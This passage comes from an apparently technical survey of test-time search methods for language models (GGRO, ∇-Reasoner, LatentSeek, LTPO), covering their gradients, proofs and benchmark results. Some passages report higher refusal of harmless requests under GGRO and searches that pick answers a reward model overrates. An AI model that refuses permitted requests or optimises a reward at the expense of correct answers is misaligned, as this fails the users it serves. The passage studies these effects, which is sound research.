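3. The generator continues greedily from the inserted token until its entropy passes the threshold again, which gives a new version of the segment.
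4. After up to eight versions, including the original, the program keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on to the next segment.

This design addresses several of the problems above. The inserted token doesn't need a high probability under the generator, so the program can insert a token like C. The generator writes everything after that token, so the later text can adapt to the change. If the gradient wrongly predicted that the jump to the new token would raise the reward, the reward model gives the new segment a low score and the program discards it.

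The entropy trigger, though, misses positions where the generator is confidently wrong. In the three-token example the entropy is only 0.36, so GGRO would never search for a replacement there, however much better C might be. Only a change made earlier in the text could help.

### What GGRO gained, and how much came from the gradient

Lin and Zhang tested GGRO on 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and 210 from MMLU-Pro. In a safety test under adversarial conditions, they also measured how often a separate classifier labeled the generator's answers harmful.

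| Generator and method | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | Harmful answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, plain answer | 84.0% | 44.1% | 54.0% |
| Llama 8B, best-of-64 | 92.8% | 52.5% | 34.3% |
| Llama 8B, SEA | 87.8% | 49.9% | 42.2% |
| Llama 8B, GGRO | 94.3% | 54.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3B, plain answer | 80.0% | 39.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3B, best-of-64 | 86.0% | 44.2% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3B, SEA | 76.0% | 30.7% | 64.1% |
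| Llama 3B, GGRO | 86.0% | 44.6% | 59.4% |

On reasoning, GGRO roughly matches best-of-64. With the larger generator, it leads on MMLU-Pro by 1.5 points, or about three questions out of 210. The figures are averages over four runs that differ by less than a point, but repeating the runs doesn't remove the chance effect of which 210 questions were chosen. GGRO generated at most eight versions of each segment instead of 64 complete answers, and it also ran faster on these two benchmarks.

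The safety gain is much larger, at eight points over best-of-64 with the larger generator. However, GGRO also refused more harmless requests than best-of-64 in a separate test (3.6% compared with 0.4%), although the plain generator refused 6.0%. On general helpfulness, a language-model judge preferred GGRO's answer to that of best-of-64 in 45.3% of comparisons and the reverse in 44.7%.

Lin and Zhang ran an ablation that comes close to a fair test of the gradient. They replaced the gradient-chosen tokens with ordinary sampling from the generator and kept the segments, scoring and selection unchanged.

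| Version of GGRO (Llama 8B) | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 54.0% | 26.0% |
| No gradient: segments sampled from the generator | 93.0% | 52.9% | 38.0% |
| Token sampled from the gradient's ranking, not the top one | 89.0% | 53.3% | 29.7% |
| Uncertainty measured by the top token's probability, not entropy | 91.0% | 52.4% | 32.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, GGRO gains 9.9 points over a plain answer, and the version without gradients gains 8.8. So nearly all of the improvement comes from scoring segments and keeping the best, which is zeroth-order search. The gradient adds about two correct answers out of 210 questions on MMLU-Pro and two out of 100 on ARC-Challenge, too few to show that it helps reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, GGRO did worse than the version without gradients when it sampled from the gradient's ranking or used a different uncertainty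 measure, which suggests that differences of this size depend heavily on such details.

Removing the gradient raised the rate of harmful answers from 26% to 38%, losing 12 points of the full method's 28-point improvement in safety. The improvement also depended on intervening often enough. On 100 of the prompts, raising the entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 cut the share of inserted tokens from 9.7% to 6.3% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 26% to 38%.

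Lin and Zhang also compared the rewards of candidate segments on 50 MMLU-Pro questions. The gradient-guided candidates had higher average and maximum rewards than the sampled ones, so the gradient does raise the reward on reasoning questions. However, the higher reward mostly does not lead to more correct answers on these questions.

### Where good answers are rare

The safety and reasoning results probably differ because the generator writes a good segment unaided more often in one setting than in the other. Suppose the search tries eight candidates and the gradient triples each candidate's chance of being good. If that chance starts at 30%, the search already finds at least one good candidate 94% of the time, so the gradient adds only 6 points. If it starts at 5%, the gradient raises the search's success rate from 34% to 73%. If it starts at 1%, the success rate rises from 8% to 22%, which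 is a smaller gain in points but nearly triple the original rate.

On MMLU-Pro, a few samples will often include the right option. In the adversarial safety test, good answers were much rarer, since the plain generator gave a harmful answer more than half the time. A refusal is also easy for a reward model to recognise, and a single word can start one.

Yuan and colleagues' safety tests show the same pattern across generators. They used 520 harmful requests, without GGRO's adversarial conditions.

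| Generator | Plain answer | Best-of-64 | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, basic training | 66.0% harmful | 43.9% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3B, basic training | 50.8% | 28.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama 8B, basic training | 14.4% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 1B, with safety training | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

SEA's lead over best-of-64 shrinks from 38 points to less than one as safe answers become common. Much of that lead doesn't come from the reward gradient. Even without the reward in its updates, SEA brought the first generator's rate down from 66.0% to 19.6%, well below best-of-64. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the random noise, which lets the search move beyond the generator's usual answers. The rewriting pass may contribute too, since the generator can drop the harmful content there.

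Rarer good answers don't guarantee GGRO a larger lead over best-of-64. In Lin and Zhang's tests, safe answers were rarer for the 3-billion-weight generator than for the larger one, yet GGRO's lead was smaller, at 6.5 points instead of 8.1. The smaller generator also had a weaker reward model, which may have ranked replacement tokens less well. GGRO also needs a good answer to be reachable by inserting a few tokens. One word can turn an answer into a refusal, but a mathematics problem that the generator almost never solves may need an idea that takes several lines to set up, and it isn't obvious how ranking single tokens could produce one.

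## Refining logits inside the decoding loop: ∇-Reasoner

Like GGRO, ∇-Reasoner changes one token at a time. GGRO chooses each replacement directly from the reward gradient, whereas ∇-Reasoner optimises the logits of the whole rest of the answer for several steps and then samples a new token from the result. Wang and colleagues published the method at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations and tested it on competition mathematics.

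### One pass through the loop

The program starts with the question and repeats these steps:

1. The generator writes a rollout from the text so far, and the program saves the logits at every position.
2. The program takes 20 gradient steps on those logits to lower the loss L = −λ · r(y|x) − log π(y|x).
3. It draws a new token for the first position only, from the softmax of the refined logits.
4. If the new token is the one already in the rollout, the program keeps it.
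5. If the new token is different, the generator writes a new rollout that starts with it, and the reward model scores both rollouts. The program keeps the new token only if its rollout scores higher.
6. The program adds the chosen token to the fixed text and moves to the next position.

Lowering L is the same as raising the weighted sum of reward and log-probability that SEA uses. Like SEA, ∇-Reasoner uses a straight-through estimator to get gradients from real tokens.

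∇-Reasoner uses the refined logits at later positions only to help choose the first token. The generator then writes everything after that token from scratch, so ∇-Reasoner needs no rewriting pass at the end and can't make several incompatible edits at once.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the loop with a simplified example from GSM8K. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise the value of the house by 150%. The greedy answer gives the new value as 80,000 × 1.5 = 120,000, for a loss of $10,000. At the multiplication sign, the program changes "×" to "+", and the generator then adds 80,000 × 1.5 to the original price. It still writes 120,000 as the total, so the program changes "120" to "200". The final answer is then the correct profit of $70,000.

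### The three parts of the gradient

Write yᵢᵥ for the weight on token v at position i, which is 1 for the token in the rollout and 0 for all the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is

∂L/∂yᵢᵥ = − log π(v | tokens before i) − Σ_{j>i} ∂ log π(yⱼ | tokens before j)/∂yᵢᵥ − λ · ∂r/∂yᵢᵥ.

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so each part pushes towards token v by the amount that follows its minus sign. (The main text of the paper and its appendix give these parts with conflicting signs, but differentiating L directly leaves no doubt.)

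The prefix part, which comes first, favours tokens that are likely under the generator given the text before them. The postfix part, the sum in the middle, favours tokens that would make the later text in the rollout more likely. The reward part favours tokens that the reward model would score higher.

Earlier gradient methods for controlling text, including COLD, often left the postfix part out of the calculation. Wang and colleagues see including it as an advantage because the end of a solution can then influence its beginning. If an early line has an error and later lines use the right value, the postfix part favours correcting the error.

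However, the postfix part can also work against a good change. In the house example, suppose the generator gives "×" a probability of 80% and "+" 15%. The prefix part then favours "×" by log(0.80/0.15), or about 1.7. Suppose the postfix part favours "×" by another 4, because the old continuation, "1.5 = 120,000", makes sense after "×" but not after "+". The reward part then has to favour "+" by more than about 5.7 before the search shifts any weight from "×" to "+". Most of that 5.7 comes from the old continuation, which the generator would replace as soon as the program tried "+".

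The reward part has a similar weakness, because the reward model also takes the old continuation as input. Comparing complete rollouts in step 5 keeps bad changes out of the answer, but it can't recover a good change that the gradient update never produced. The gradient is therefore better suited to fixing a small error in an otherwise sound solution than to finding a different approach.

### Twenty small steps

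Wang and colleagues take the 20 steps with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and lower the step size from 0.01 to 0.001. The length of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so a logit can move by about 0.11 in total, compared with about 1 in Lin and Zhang's tests of SEA.

If the leading token's logit falls by 0.11 and a second token's rises by 0.11, the gap shrinks by 0.22. At the sampling temperature of 0.5, this multiplies the second token's odds against the leading token by exp(0.44), or about 1.6. If the two tokens started at 90% and 10%, the second would rise to about 15%.

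With these settings, the refined probabilities stay close to the generator's own, and when a token changes, the cause is usually the random draw in step 3. ∇-Reasoner would then work much like a search that redraws uncertain tokens at random and keeps the redraws that raise the reward, with a mild bias from the gradient. The paper's table of settings omits λ, but no value of λ would change this calculation much, because Adam rescales the gradient.

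### The shortcuts

Without shortcuts, the loop would need up to 20 forward and backward passes through two large models for every token of the answer, and often a new rollout. Wang and colleagues add three shortcuts and report that without any one of them a single question could take several hours.

Both models receive only the most probable token at each position, so the derivative of L with respect to the tokens stays the same until one of those tokens changes. Gradient caching saves this derivative and reuses it until then, repeating only the last stage, from tokens to logits, which takes little compute. This loses no accuracy, and it avoided 63.8% of the model calls needed for gradients.

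With rollout reuse, once the program chooses a token, it uses the rest of the winning rollout as the starting point for the next position instead of generating a new one. This removed 74.1% of the calls that generate tokens one by one.

The third shortcut skips positions where a change is unlikely. The program optimises a position only if the entropy of its next-token probabilities is above 0.25 and the length of its gradient is above 8. An entropy of 0.25 corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 93% and 7%, so this threshold is much lower than GGRO's. ∇-Reasoner could optimise the position in the three-token example, which GGRO would skip. The two thresholds together skipped 89.2% of the optimisation steps.

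The program also stops searching after eight rollouts, including the first, and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Because it searches from left to right, it may not reach the end of a long solution. With 89.2% of positions skipped, a 500-token solution has about 54 left to optimise. If one draw in five at those positions gives a different token, the seven new rollouts are used up after 35 positions, about two thirds of the way through. The program never revises a token it has already chosen.

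### The distribution behind the loss

The loss L scores a single answer. To see which answers it favours overall, consider a generator that writes answers with some distribution ρ instead of its original distribution π, and give it the objective

F(ρ) = −λ · E_ρ[r(y|x)] + KL(ρ‖π).

E_ρ is the average over answers drawn from ρ. KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(ρ/π) over those answers, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Lowering F means raising the average reward without moving too far from the original generator. Researchers commonly use an objective of this kind to train language models on human preferences, and call the method KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

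The best ρ is the target distribution that QAlign samples from, with λ in place of 1/β:

target(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(λ · r(y|x)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting into F gives

F(ρ) = E_ρ[log ρ − log π − λr] = KL(ρ‖target) − log Z.

Z doesn't depend on ρ, and the divergence is never negative, so F is lowest when ρ equals the target.

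For example, suppose the generator answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The target is correct 23% of the time at λ = 1 and 69% of the time at λ = 3. At λ = 1, F is −0.10 for the unchanged generator and −0.16 at the target. It is 1.30 if the generator always answers correctly, because the penalty for moving so far outweighs the extra reward.

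The loss L equals −log target(y|x) plus a constant, so the answer with the lowest loss is the most probable answer under the target. That answer can be quite different from a typical sample. Suppose the target gives 4% to a wrong answer with only one natural wording, and 1% to each of 96 wordings of the right answer. A random draw from the target is right 96% of the time, but the answer with the lowest loss is wrong.

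### A search that imitates training

Wang and colleagues prove that a gradient search on individual answers can draw from the same target that training would reach. The theorem treats each answer as a point in a continuous space. It begins with a cloud of points drawn from π and moves each one according to

dy = −∇L(y) dt + √2 dW,

where dW is a small random displacement at each moment. Every point thus slides downhill on the loss while noise jostles it. As time goes on, the distribution of the cloud approaches the target.

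The proof follows the whole cloud. Adding a little probability at a point y changes F at the rate L(y) + log ρ(y) + 1, and F falls fastest when each point moves down the slope of this quantity. (Mathematicians call such a path a Wasserstein gradient flow, after the measure of distance that counts how far the points travel.) The velocity is −∇L − ∇log ρ, and because ρ∇log ρ equals ∇ρ, the density changes according to

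∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇L) + Δρ.

The first term on the right moves probability toward lower loss. The second describes diffusion, the way ink spreads in water, and random noise of size √2 spreads points in exactly this way. So the noisy search on single answers and the steepest descent of F change the cloud identically. The cloud stops changing when ρ∇L + ∇ρ = 0, which gives ρ ∝ exp(−L). This is π · exp(λr), the target.

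The proof in the appendix starts with the wrong sign on the term that carries probability, which would move answers toward higher loss and run the diffusion backwards. A second error in the last line restores the correct equation, so the theorem holds as stated.

Wang and colleagues describe the search as a "deamortized" version of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, because it does new computation for each answer instead of training the model once for all later questions.

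### What the algorithm leaves out

∇-Reasoner differs from the process in the theorem in several ways, and a simple example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an answer is a single number x, which the generator draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the reward is x and λ = 1, the target is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

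∇-Reasoner adds no noise to its gradient steps. In the simple case, descent without noise moves every starting point to exactly 1, the peak of the target, so no variety remains. SEA adds noise, but Lin and Zhang blame its noisy logit updates for much of its incoherent text, so leaving out the noise may be sensible in practice.

The theorem also assumes unlimited time, whereas ∇-Reasoner takes 20 steps. Twenty plain gradient steps of size 0.01 cover only 18% of the distance. The points end up with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.82, much closer to the generator's distribution than to the target.

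The theorem differs from the program most in assuming that the generator and the reward model assign sensible values to points between tokens, which don't occur in real text. The straight-through estimator passes only real tokens to the models, so the search follows a substitute for the true gradient of the loss, as in SEA. In the theorem, the updates also apply to the answer itself, while the program updates the logits that produce it, so the two follow different paths.

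The test in step 5 isn't part of the theorem either, and it moves the search away from the target. It compares only the rewards, not the log-probabilities, so it always accepts a higher-scoring rollout, however unlikely the generator was to write it. QAlign's chain comes to follow the target because it sometimes accepts a lower reward. ∇-Reasoner is more like best-of-N in this respect, and it will choose an answer that the reward model overrates whenever the search finds one. The main protection against nonsense is that the generator writes every rollout.

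The theorem gives a reason to lower the loss, but it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the program that Wang and colleagues ran. It also doesn't show that a search needs gradients to reach the target, since QAlign reaches it using only reward values.

### Accuracy

The generators were the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 math model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen generators used a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and Llama used an 8-billion-parameter one. ∇-Reasoner was limited to eight rollouts per question, while self-consistency and best-of-N each generated eight. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens on MATH-500 and the AMC, and 3,072 on the AIME. The AMC, an easier American competition than the AIME, supplied 83 problems. All scores are percentages.

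| Generator and method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, greedy | 43.8 | 33.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen base, self-consistency | 69.8 | 49.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen base, best-of-8 | 70.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen base, tree-of-thought | 57.8 | 42.4 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen base, reasoning-as-planning | 68.6 | 50.1 | 18.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen base, ∇-Reasoner | 71.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
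| Qwen instruct, greedy | 71.2 | 43.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen instruct, self-consistency | 76.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen instruct, best-of-8 | 77.8 | 55.9 | 22.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen instruct, tree-of-thought | 75.4 | 48.2 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen instruct, reasoning-as-planning | 80.2 | 54.6 | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen instruct, ∇-Reasoner | 80.4 | 56.8 | 26.6 | 20.0 |
| Llama instruct, greedy | 40.6 | 19.3 | – | – |
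| Llama instruct, self-consistency | 54.8 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Llama instruct, best-of-8 | 52.2 | 26.1 | – | – |
| Llama instruct, tree-of-thought | 50.2 | 25.6 | – | – |
| Llama instruct, reasoning-as-planning | 55.4 | 25.8 | – | – |
| Llama instruct, ∇-Reasoner | 55.8 | 28.9 | – | – |

Wang and colleagues left out the AIME for Llama because it was too weak to give meaningful results.

∇-Reasoner gains a lot over greedy decoding, but simple sampling methods achieve most of the same gain. On MATH-500, ∇-Reasoner raised the base Qwen model's score by 27.2 points, and best-of-8 raised it by 26.4. With Llama, ∇-Reasoner gained 15.2 points, and majority voting, which needs no reward model, gained 14.2. The abstract reports an improvement of more than 20% on a difficult mathematics benchmark, seemingly over greedy decoding.

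∇-Reasoner beats its closest rivals on MATH-500 by only a few problems. With the instruction-tuned Qwen model, it scores 80.4% against 80.2% for reasoning-as-planning, a difference of one problem out of 500. It leads reasoning-as-planning by two problems with Llama, and best-of-8 by four with the base Qwen model. All of the MATH-500 scores come from a single run. If 100 of the 500 questions were close to a coin toss for the generator, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about seven problems. ∇-Reasoner's larger leads over best-of-8, 13 problems with the instruction-tuned Qwen model and 18 with Llama, are harder to attribute to chance.

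Scores on the smaller benchmarks are averages over four runs, so each AIME score covers 120 attempts at that year's 30 problems. On the 2024 problems, ∇-Reasoner gets one more attempt right than its closest rivals with the base Qwen model and two more with the instruction-tuned one. On the 2025 problems, self-consistency gets six more right than ∇-Reasoner with the base model and three more with the instruction-tuned one. Wang and colleagues write that their method leads on every benchmark with the instruction-tuned generators, but the 2025 results contradict this.

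The results are more convincing together than individually. ∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8, which uses the same reward model, in all ten combinations of generator and benchmark, by an average of 2.0 points. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of winning all ten would be about one in a thousand. ∇-Reasoner's small advantage over best-of-8 with the same number of rollouts therefore looks real, although it uses extra computation for gradients. It beat self-consistency in eight combinations and lost in two, with an average lead of only 0.75 points.

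The comparison with the tree-search baselines is less informative because Wang and colleagues ran them with the default settings of an existing software library. Reasoning-as-planning scored 80.2% on MATH-500 with the instruction-tuned Qwen model but 1.6% on the 2024 AIME, below greedy decoding, so the defaults probably didn't suit the harder problems.

Wang and colleagues also trained the base Qwen model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on 35,000 problems. The trained model scored 70.8% on MATH-500, 52.8% on the AMC, 20.8% on the 2024 AIME and 16.7% on the 2025 AIME. ∇-Reasoner roughly matches these scores without training anything, but so does best-of-8, which comes within 3.4 points of the trained model on every benchmark. Training and search can also be combined, so these results don't settle which is the better use of computation.

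Replacing the 4-billion-weight reward model with a stronger one of 8 billion weights barely changed the instruction-tuned Qwen model's scores, which rose from 80.4% to 80.8% on MATH-500 (two problems) and from 56.8% to 57.1% on the AMC. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to use the smaller reward model, which needs less compute. The small gains could also mean that the scores depend little on the quality of the gradient.

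A baseline's score can vary between laboratories by more than any of these leads. Yu and colleagues measured the same Llama generator at 50.6% on MATH-500 with a single chain of thought, and at 46.8% when they asked for the answer in JSON. Wang and colleagues measured it at 40.6%. The prompts and length limits probably differ, so comparing ∇-Reasoner's 55.8% with scores from other papers is unsafe.

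### Rejected proposals

The strongest evidence for using the gradient comes from measurements of reward, which a search can raise without making the answer more accurate. Wang and colleagues counted how often a candidate's reward failed to exceed the best so far.

| Generator | Plain sampling | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | 65.9% | 32.8% |
| Qwen instruct | 66.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama instruct | 66.9% | 40.1% |

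Plain sampling, whose 66% failure rate matches theory, is a poor baseline here. A fairer baseline is ∇-Reasoner with new tokens drawn from the generator's original logits.

Without the gradient, the current rollout and the new one would be two draws from the same distribution, so each would score higher half the time. Since the current rollout has often already outscored others, the new one would score higher somewhat less than half the time. The program should therefore reject at least 50% of its proposals. All three measured rejection rates are lower, so the gradient does seem to help.

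How much the gradients help depends on whether the first rollout counts as a success. The 66% figure counts the first sample as one. If Wang and colleagues counted ∇-Reasoner's first rollout the same way, the floor for a version without gradients drops from 50% to 44% with eight rollouts, and to 33% if a question triggers only three. Their definition covers only candidates that the optimisation produced, which suggests that they excluded the first rollout and that 50% is the right floor.

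If the gradient can improve a token's odds by a factor of only about 1.6, it can raise the share of accepted proposals from 50% to about 61% at most. With the Qwen generators, the program accepted more than that, 67% and 71%. The gradient threshold may explain the difference. The program redraws a token only where the gradient is large, and the current token may be a poor one in those places. The gradient would then be useful mainly for choosing where to make a change, and the generator would supply the new token. Comparing versions with and without the threshold would test this.

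The extra accepted proposals made ∇-Reasoner only slightly more accurate than best-of-8. Its score improvements may be smaller, since a new rollout that shares half its text with the old one will often get a similar score. Some may also raise the score without changing whether the answer is correct.

### Limits and later work

Wang and colleagues state three limitations. The first is that the generator and the reward model appear to limit how well the method can perform, especially on a small budget.

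The generator and the reward model must also share a vocabulary. The search uses the reward gradient to adjust one number per vocabulary token, so entry 5,000 must stand for the same word piece in both models. The experiments therefore paired Qwen generators with a Qwen-based reward model and Llama with a Llama-based one. Converting the text from one vocabulary to the other wouldn't remove this requirement, because the conversion is a discrete step with no gradient.

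The remaining limitation is that software for serving language models to many users at once is built to generate tokens, so adding gradient steps would take careful redesign.

All the tests used outcome rewards and fairly short solutions. Wang and colleagues show that the loss can also use a process reward by summing the scores of individual steps, so that each token receives a gradient from every step it could affect. They suggest applying the method to models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, but leave this to future work. This would be a demanding test because the method would have to backpropagate through rollouts of many thousands of tokens, and eight rollouts would cover only a small part of the possible continuations.

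Related papers from later in 2026 don't include a second measurement of ∇-Reasoner. Lin and Zhang tested GGRO with the same Llama generator and Skywork reward model, but neither they nor Yu and colleagues used ∇-Reasoner as a baseline. *LatentWeave* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ∇-Reasoner as a direct predecessor of its own method, which answers questions about images. Like ∇-Reasoner, that method revises part of an answer and has the generator rewrite the rest, but it adjusts hidden states instead of logits and uses the score-function gradient, so its scorer doesn't have to be differentiable or share the generator's vocabulary.

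## Policy-gradient search in hidden states

∇-Reasoner needs a differentiable reward model that shares the generator's vocabulary. LatentSeek, LTPO and GradCuit use only the reward's value, so they need neither property. Each adjusts a small set of vectors inside the generator for one question, then discards them. In all three, the generator scores its own output. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) groups LTPO and ∇-Reasoner as gradient-based optimisation, although only ∇-Reasoner differentiates the reward model.

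### The update

With z for the adjustable vectors, the score-function gradient is the average of r(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x, z) over sampled answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With one sampled answer and a step size η, the update is therefore

z ← z + η · r(y|x) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | earlier tokens, x, z).

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the true gradient, because the average of ∇ log π is Σ ∇π, the gradient of a sum that always equals 1, and so is zero. But when each update uses only one answer, the constant can reverse the update's direction. Rewards between 0 and 1 make the answer just written more likely, while rewards between −1 and 0 make it less likely. LatentSeek and GradCuit use rewards between −1 and 0 and normally decode greedily, so each update pushes the generator away from its last answer.

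Moving away from a wrong answer can favour another wrong answer over the right one. Suppose a generator gives wrong answer A 60% of the time, wrong answer B 30% and right answer C 10%, and a program adjusts the three logits directly with a step size of 1. After A fails, A's logit falls by 0.4, B's rises by 0.3 and C's rises by only 0.1, so the next greedy answer is B. The search then tries A, A, B, A and B before reaching C on its eighth attempt. Independent sampling would need ten attempts on average. The gradient direction helps a little here, but only if something recognises C as correct.

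### How LatentSeek works

Li and colleagues built LatentSeek around the hidden states in the generator's last layer, the vectors that the network turns directly into logits. The generator first writes a greedy chain of thought. The program saves the hidden states behind the first part of that answer, usually the first 10% or 20% of its tokens, and then repeats a loop:

1. The generator checks its own answer with four prompts, which cover the final result, its understanding of the question, the calculations and whether the answer is complete. The program combines the verdicts into a reward between −1 and 0.
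2. If the reward passes a threshold, the search stops.
3. Otherwise, the program updates the saved hidden states.
4. Each state decodes into a token without regard to its neighbours. The generator then continues normally from those tokens to a new final answer.

The search makes at most ten updates. It averaged 0.86 per question on GSM8K and 1.23 on MATH-500, so the first answer often passed.

Only the token at position t depends directly on the hidden state zₜ, which makes the gradient simple. If w_v is the vector that the last layer stores for token v, and p_v is that token's probability, then

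∇ log π(yₜ | zₜ) = w_yₜ − Σ_v p_v · w_v.

A negative reward moves the state away from the current token's vector and towards the probability-weighted average of the vocabulary's vectors. The size of the reward affects only the length of this move, and Adam's rescaling removes most of that effect, so rewards of −0.3 and −1 produce the same first update. The graded reward therefore matters mainly for deciding when to stop.

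Treating the positions as independent is an approximation, since a word normally depends on the words before it. Li and colleagues argue that full dependence would concentrate the search on the first token. They also draw an analogy to interactive proofs, in which a verifier can check hard claims by questioning provers who can't talk to each other. They present the analogy as a heuristic because it ignores how the updates find the tokens.

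### Results and garbled text

Li and colleagues tested LatentSeek on five generators with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They asked for the final answer either in a LaTeX box or as JSON. Best-of-N and voting each used three samples, and best-of-N used the same self-reward as LatentSeek. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark and format | Chain of thought | Best-of-3 | Vote of 3 | LatentSeek |
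|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, box | 73.4 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, box | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024, box | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024, JSON | 0.7 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 7.3 |

Gains varied widely between generators. On GSM8K with boxed answers, LatentSeek raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 50.2% to 78.5% and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's from 92.0% to 92.5%. However, Yu and colleagues measured Llama's starting accuracy at 81.7%. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 68.1% with boxed answers but 15.3% with JSON, so many of its failures were probably formatting errors. LatentSeek raised the JSON score to 44.2%, with a step size of 10 instead of the usual 0.03. Li and colleagues set the step size and the share of optimised tokens separately for different models, benchmarks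 and formats.

LatentSeek's answers often begin with broken English. One correct solution to a word problem opens with "Let find this, let'll more understand it down step two", and another refers to "total downloads of downloads". Changing neighbouring tokens separately commonly causes errors like these.

Li and colleagues suggest that the best reasoning path for a language model may differ from a human one, but the examples support only the weaker conclusion that a generator can recover from a damaged opening. Only the start is garbled, and the generator writes the rest normally. The tests don't show that the garbled wording itself helps. It may only lead the generator to a different reasoning path.

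Where the change happens seems to matter. When Li and colleagues optimised tokens starting 40% of the way through the answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.2 points over chain of thought. The usual version, which starts earlier and so leaves more of the solution to rewrite, gained 12.7 points.

### What LatentSeek's controls leave open

Li and colleagues ran two controls on GSM8K to test whether LatentSeek's guided updates matter. The first added Gaussian noise to the initial hidden states once and returned the resulting answer, scoring 13.7 points below LatentSeek on average. The second replaced the self-reward with a constant −1 and scored 14.2 points below LatentSeek, but was tested only with the JSON format.

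Unlike LatentSeek, the noise control got a single try and no reward. The constant-reward control could make as many updates as LatentSeek, but its reward of −1 could never pass the threshold, so it couldn't stop when it reached a good answer. Both performed about as well as plain chain of thought, which shows that disturbing the hidden states alone doesn't improve answers. The controls don't show how much of LatentSeek's gain comes from the direction of its updates and how much from checking several answers.

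That benefit can be large. On GSM8K, the generators' self-reward agreed with the true verdict on 82.7% of the answers that the search explored. Suppose each attempt is right 60% of the time and a checker judges it correctly 83% of the time. If the attempts and the checker's errors are independent, retrying until the checker accepts would raise accuracy from 60% to 88%. Real generators repeat their mistakes, in answering and in checking, so the actual gain should be smaller.

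Comparing LatentSeek with best-of-10 under the same self-reward gives a better idea of how much LatentSeek's updates contribute. Excluding the 1.5-billion-weight model, whose formatting trouble distorts the average, chain of thought scored 73.1% on GSM8K with JSON, best-of-10 scored 81.5% and LatentSeek scored 85.4%. Sampling and checking alone achieved about two thirds of LatentSeek's gain over chain of thought. The remaining four points could come from the update direction or from another difference between greedy restarts and ordinary samples.

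LatentSeek improved only slightly on chain of thought when a trained mathematics reward model replaced its self-reward. It scored 64.8% on GSM8K with JSON, compared with 61.6% for chain of thought and 77.2% with the self-reward.

### The oracle test

Li and colleagues also replaced the self-reward with an oracle, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one and returns 0 if they match and −1 if they don't. This raised average accuracy from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K, from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500 and from 8.6% to 13.0% on the 2024 AIME.

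The oracle gives the search almost no direction, because every wrong answer gets the same −1. Until the right answer appears, the search makes the same kind of update as the constant-reward control, but the oracle stops the search at the first success. The control scored 63.0% on GSM8K with JSON, while the oracle version averaged 90.2% over both formats. Tuning and format account for some of that gap, but most of it must come from stopping at the right answer.

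The result therefore measures coverage. It shows that nudging the hidden states produces varied attempts, and that the generator can correctly answer many questions it first gets wrong. Li and colleagues didn't give ordinary sampling the same oracle and number of tries, so the result doesn't show that searching hidden states works better than searching text.

A run with up to 256 updates has the same problem. With the oracle, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model reached 82.8% on MATH-500 after an average of 61.8 updates per problem. The unsolved problems used all 256 updates and contributed about 44 to that average, so the solved ones averaged about 21 updates. Li and colleagues compare this result with an earlier search that reached 81.8% with 256 samples, but that search used a learned process reward model instead of the answer key.

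On the 2024 AIME, the same model solved 7 of the 30 problems (23.3%). This result is not evidence of reasoning, because an AIME answer has only 1,000 possible values, and a program that made 256 random guesses per problem and checked each against the answer key would solve 22.6% of the problems on average.

This oracle requires an answer key, which new questions do not have. Where an exact checker exists, as in programming, both LatentSeek and best-of-N could stop at the first success.

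### LTPO: noise and confidence

LTPO writes an answer only after the search ends, whereas LatentSeek has to write a complete answer to score each update. Ye and colleagues add placeholder tokens after the question, usually between two and ten, and state in the prompt that these tokens may contain useful "compressed latent reasoning information". LTPO then optimises the tokens' embeddings, the vectors fed into the network.

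At each step, the program adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to the current vectors H and runs the generator once to get a reward R. It then makes the update

H ← H + η · R · ε/σ².

The noise shrinks over a number of steps, usually 20. Ye and colleagues found that keeping the vectors with the highest reward worked better than using those from the last step.

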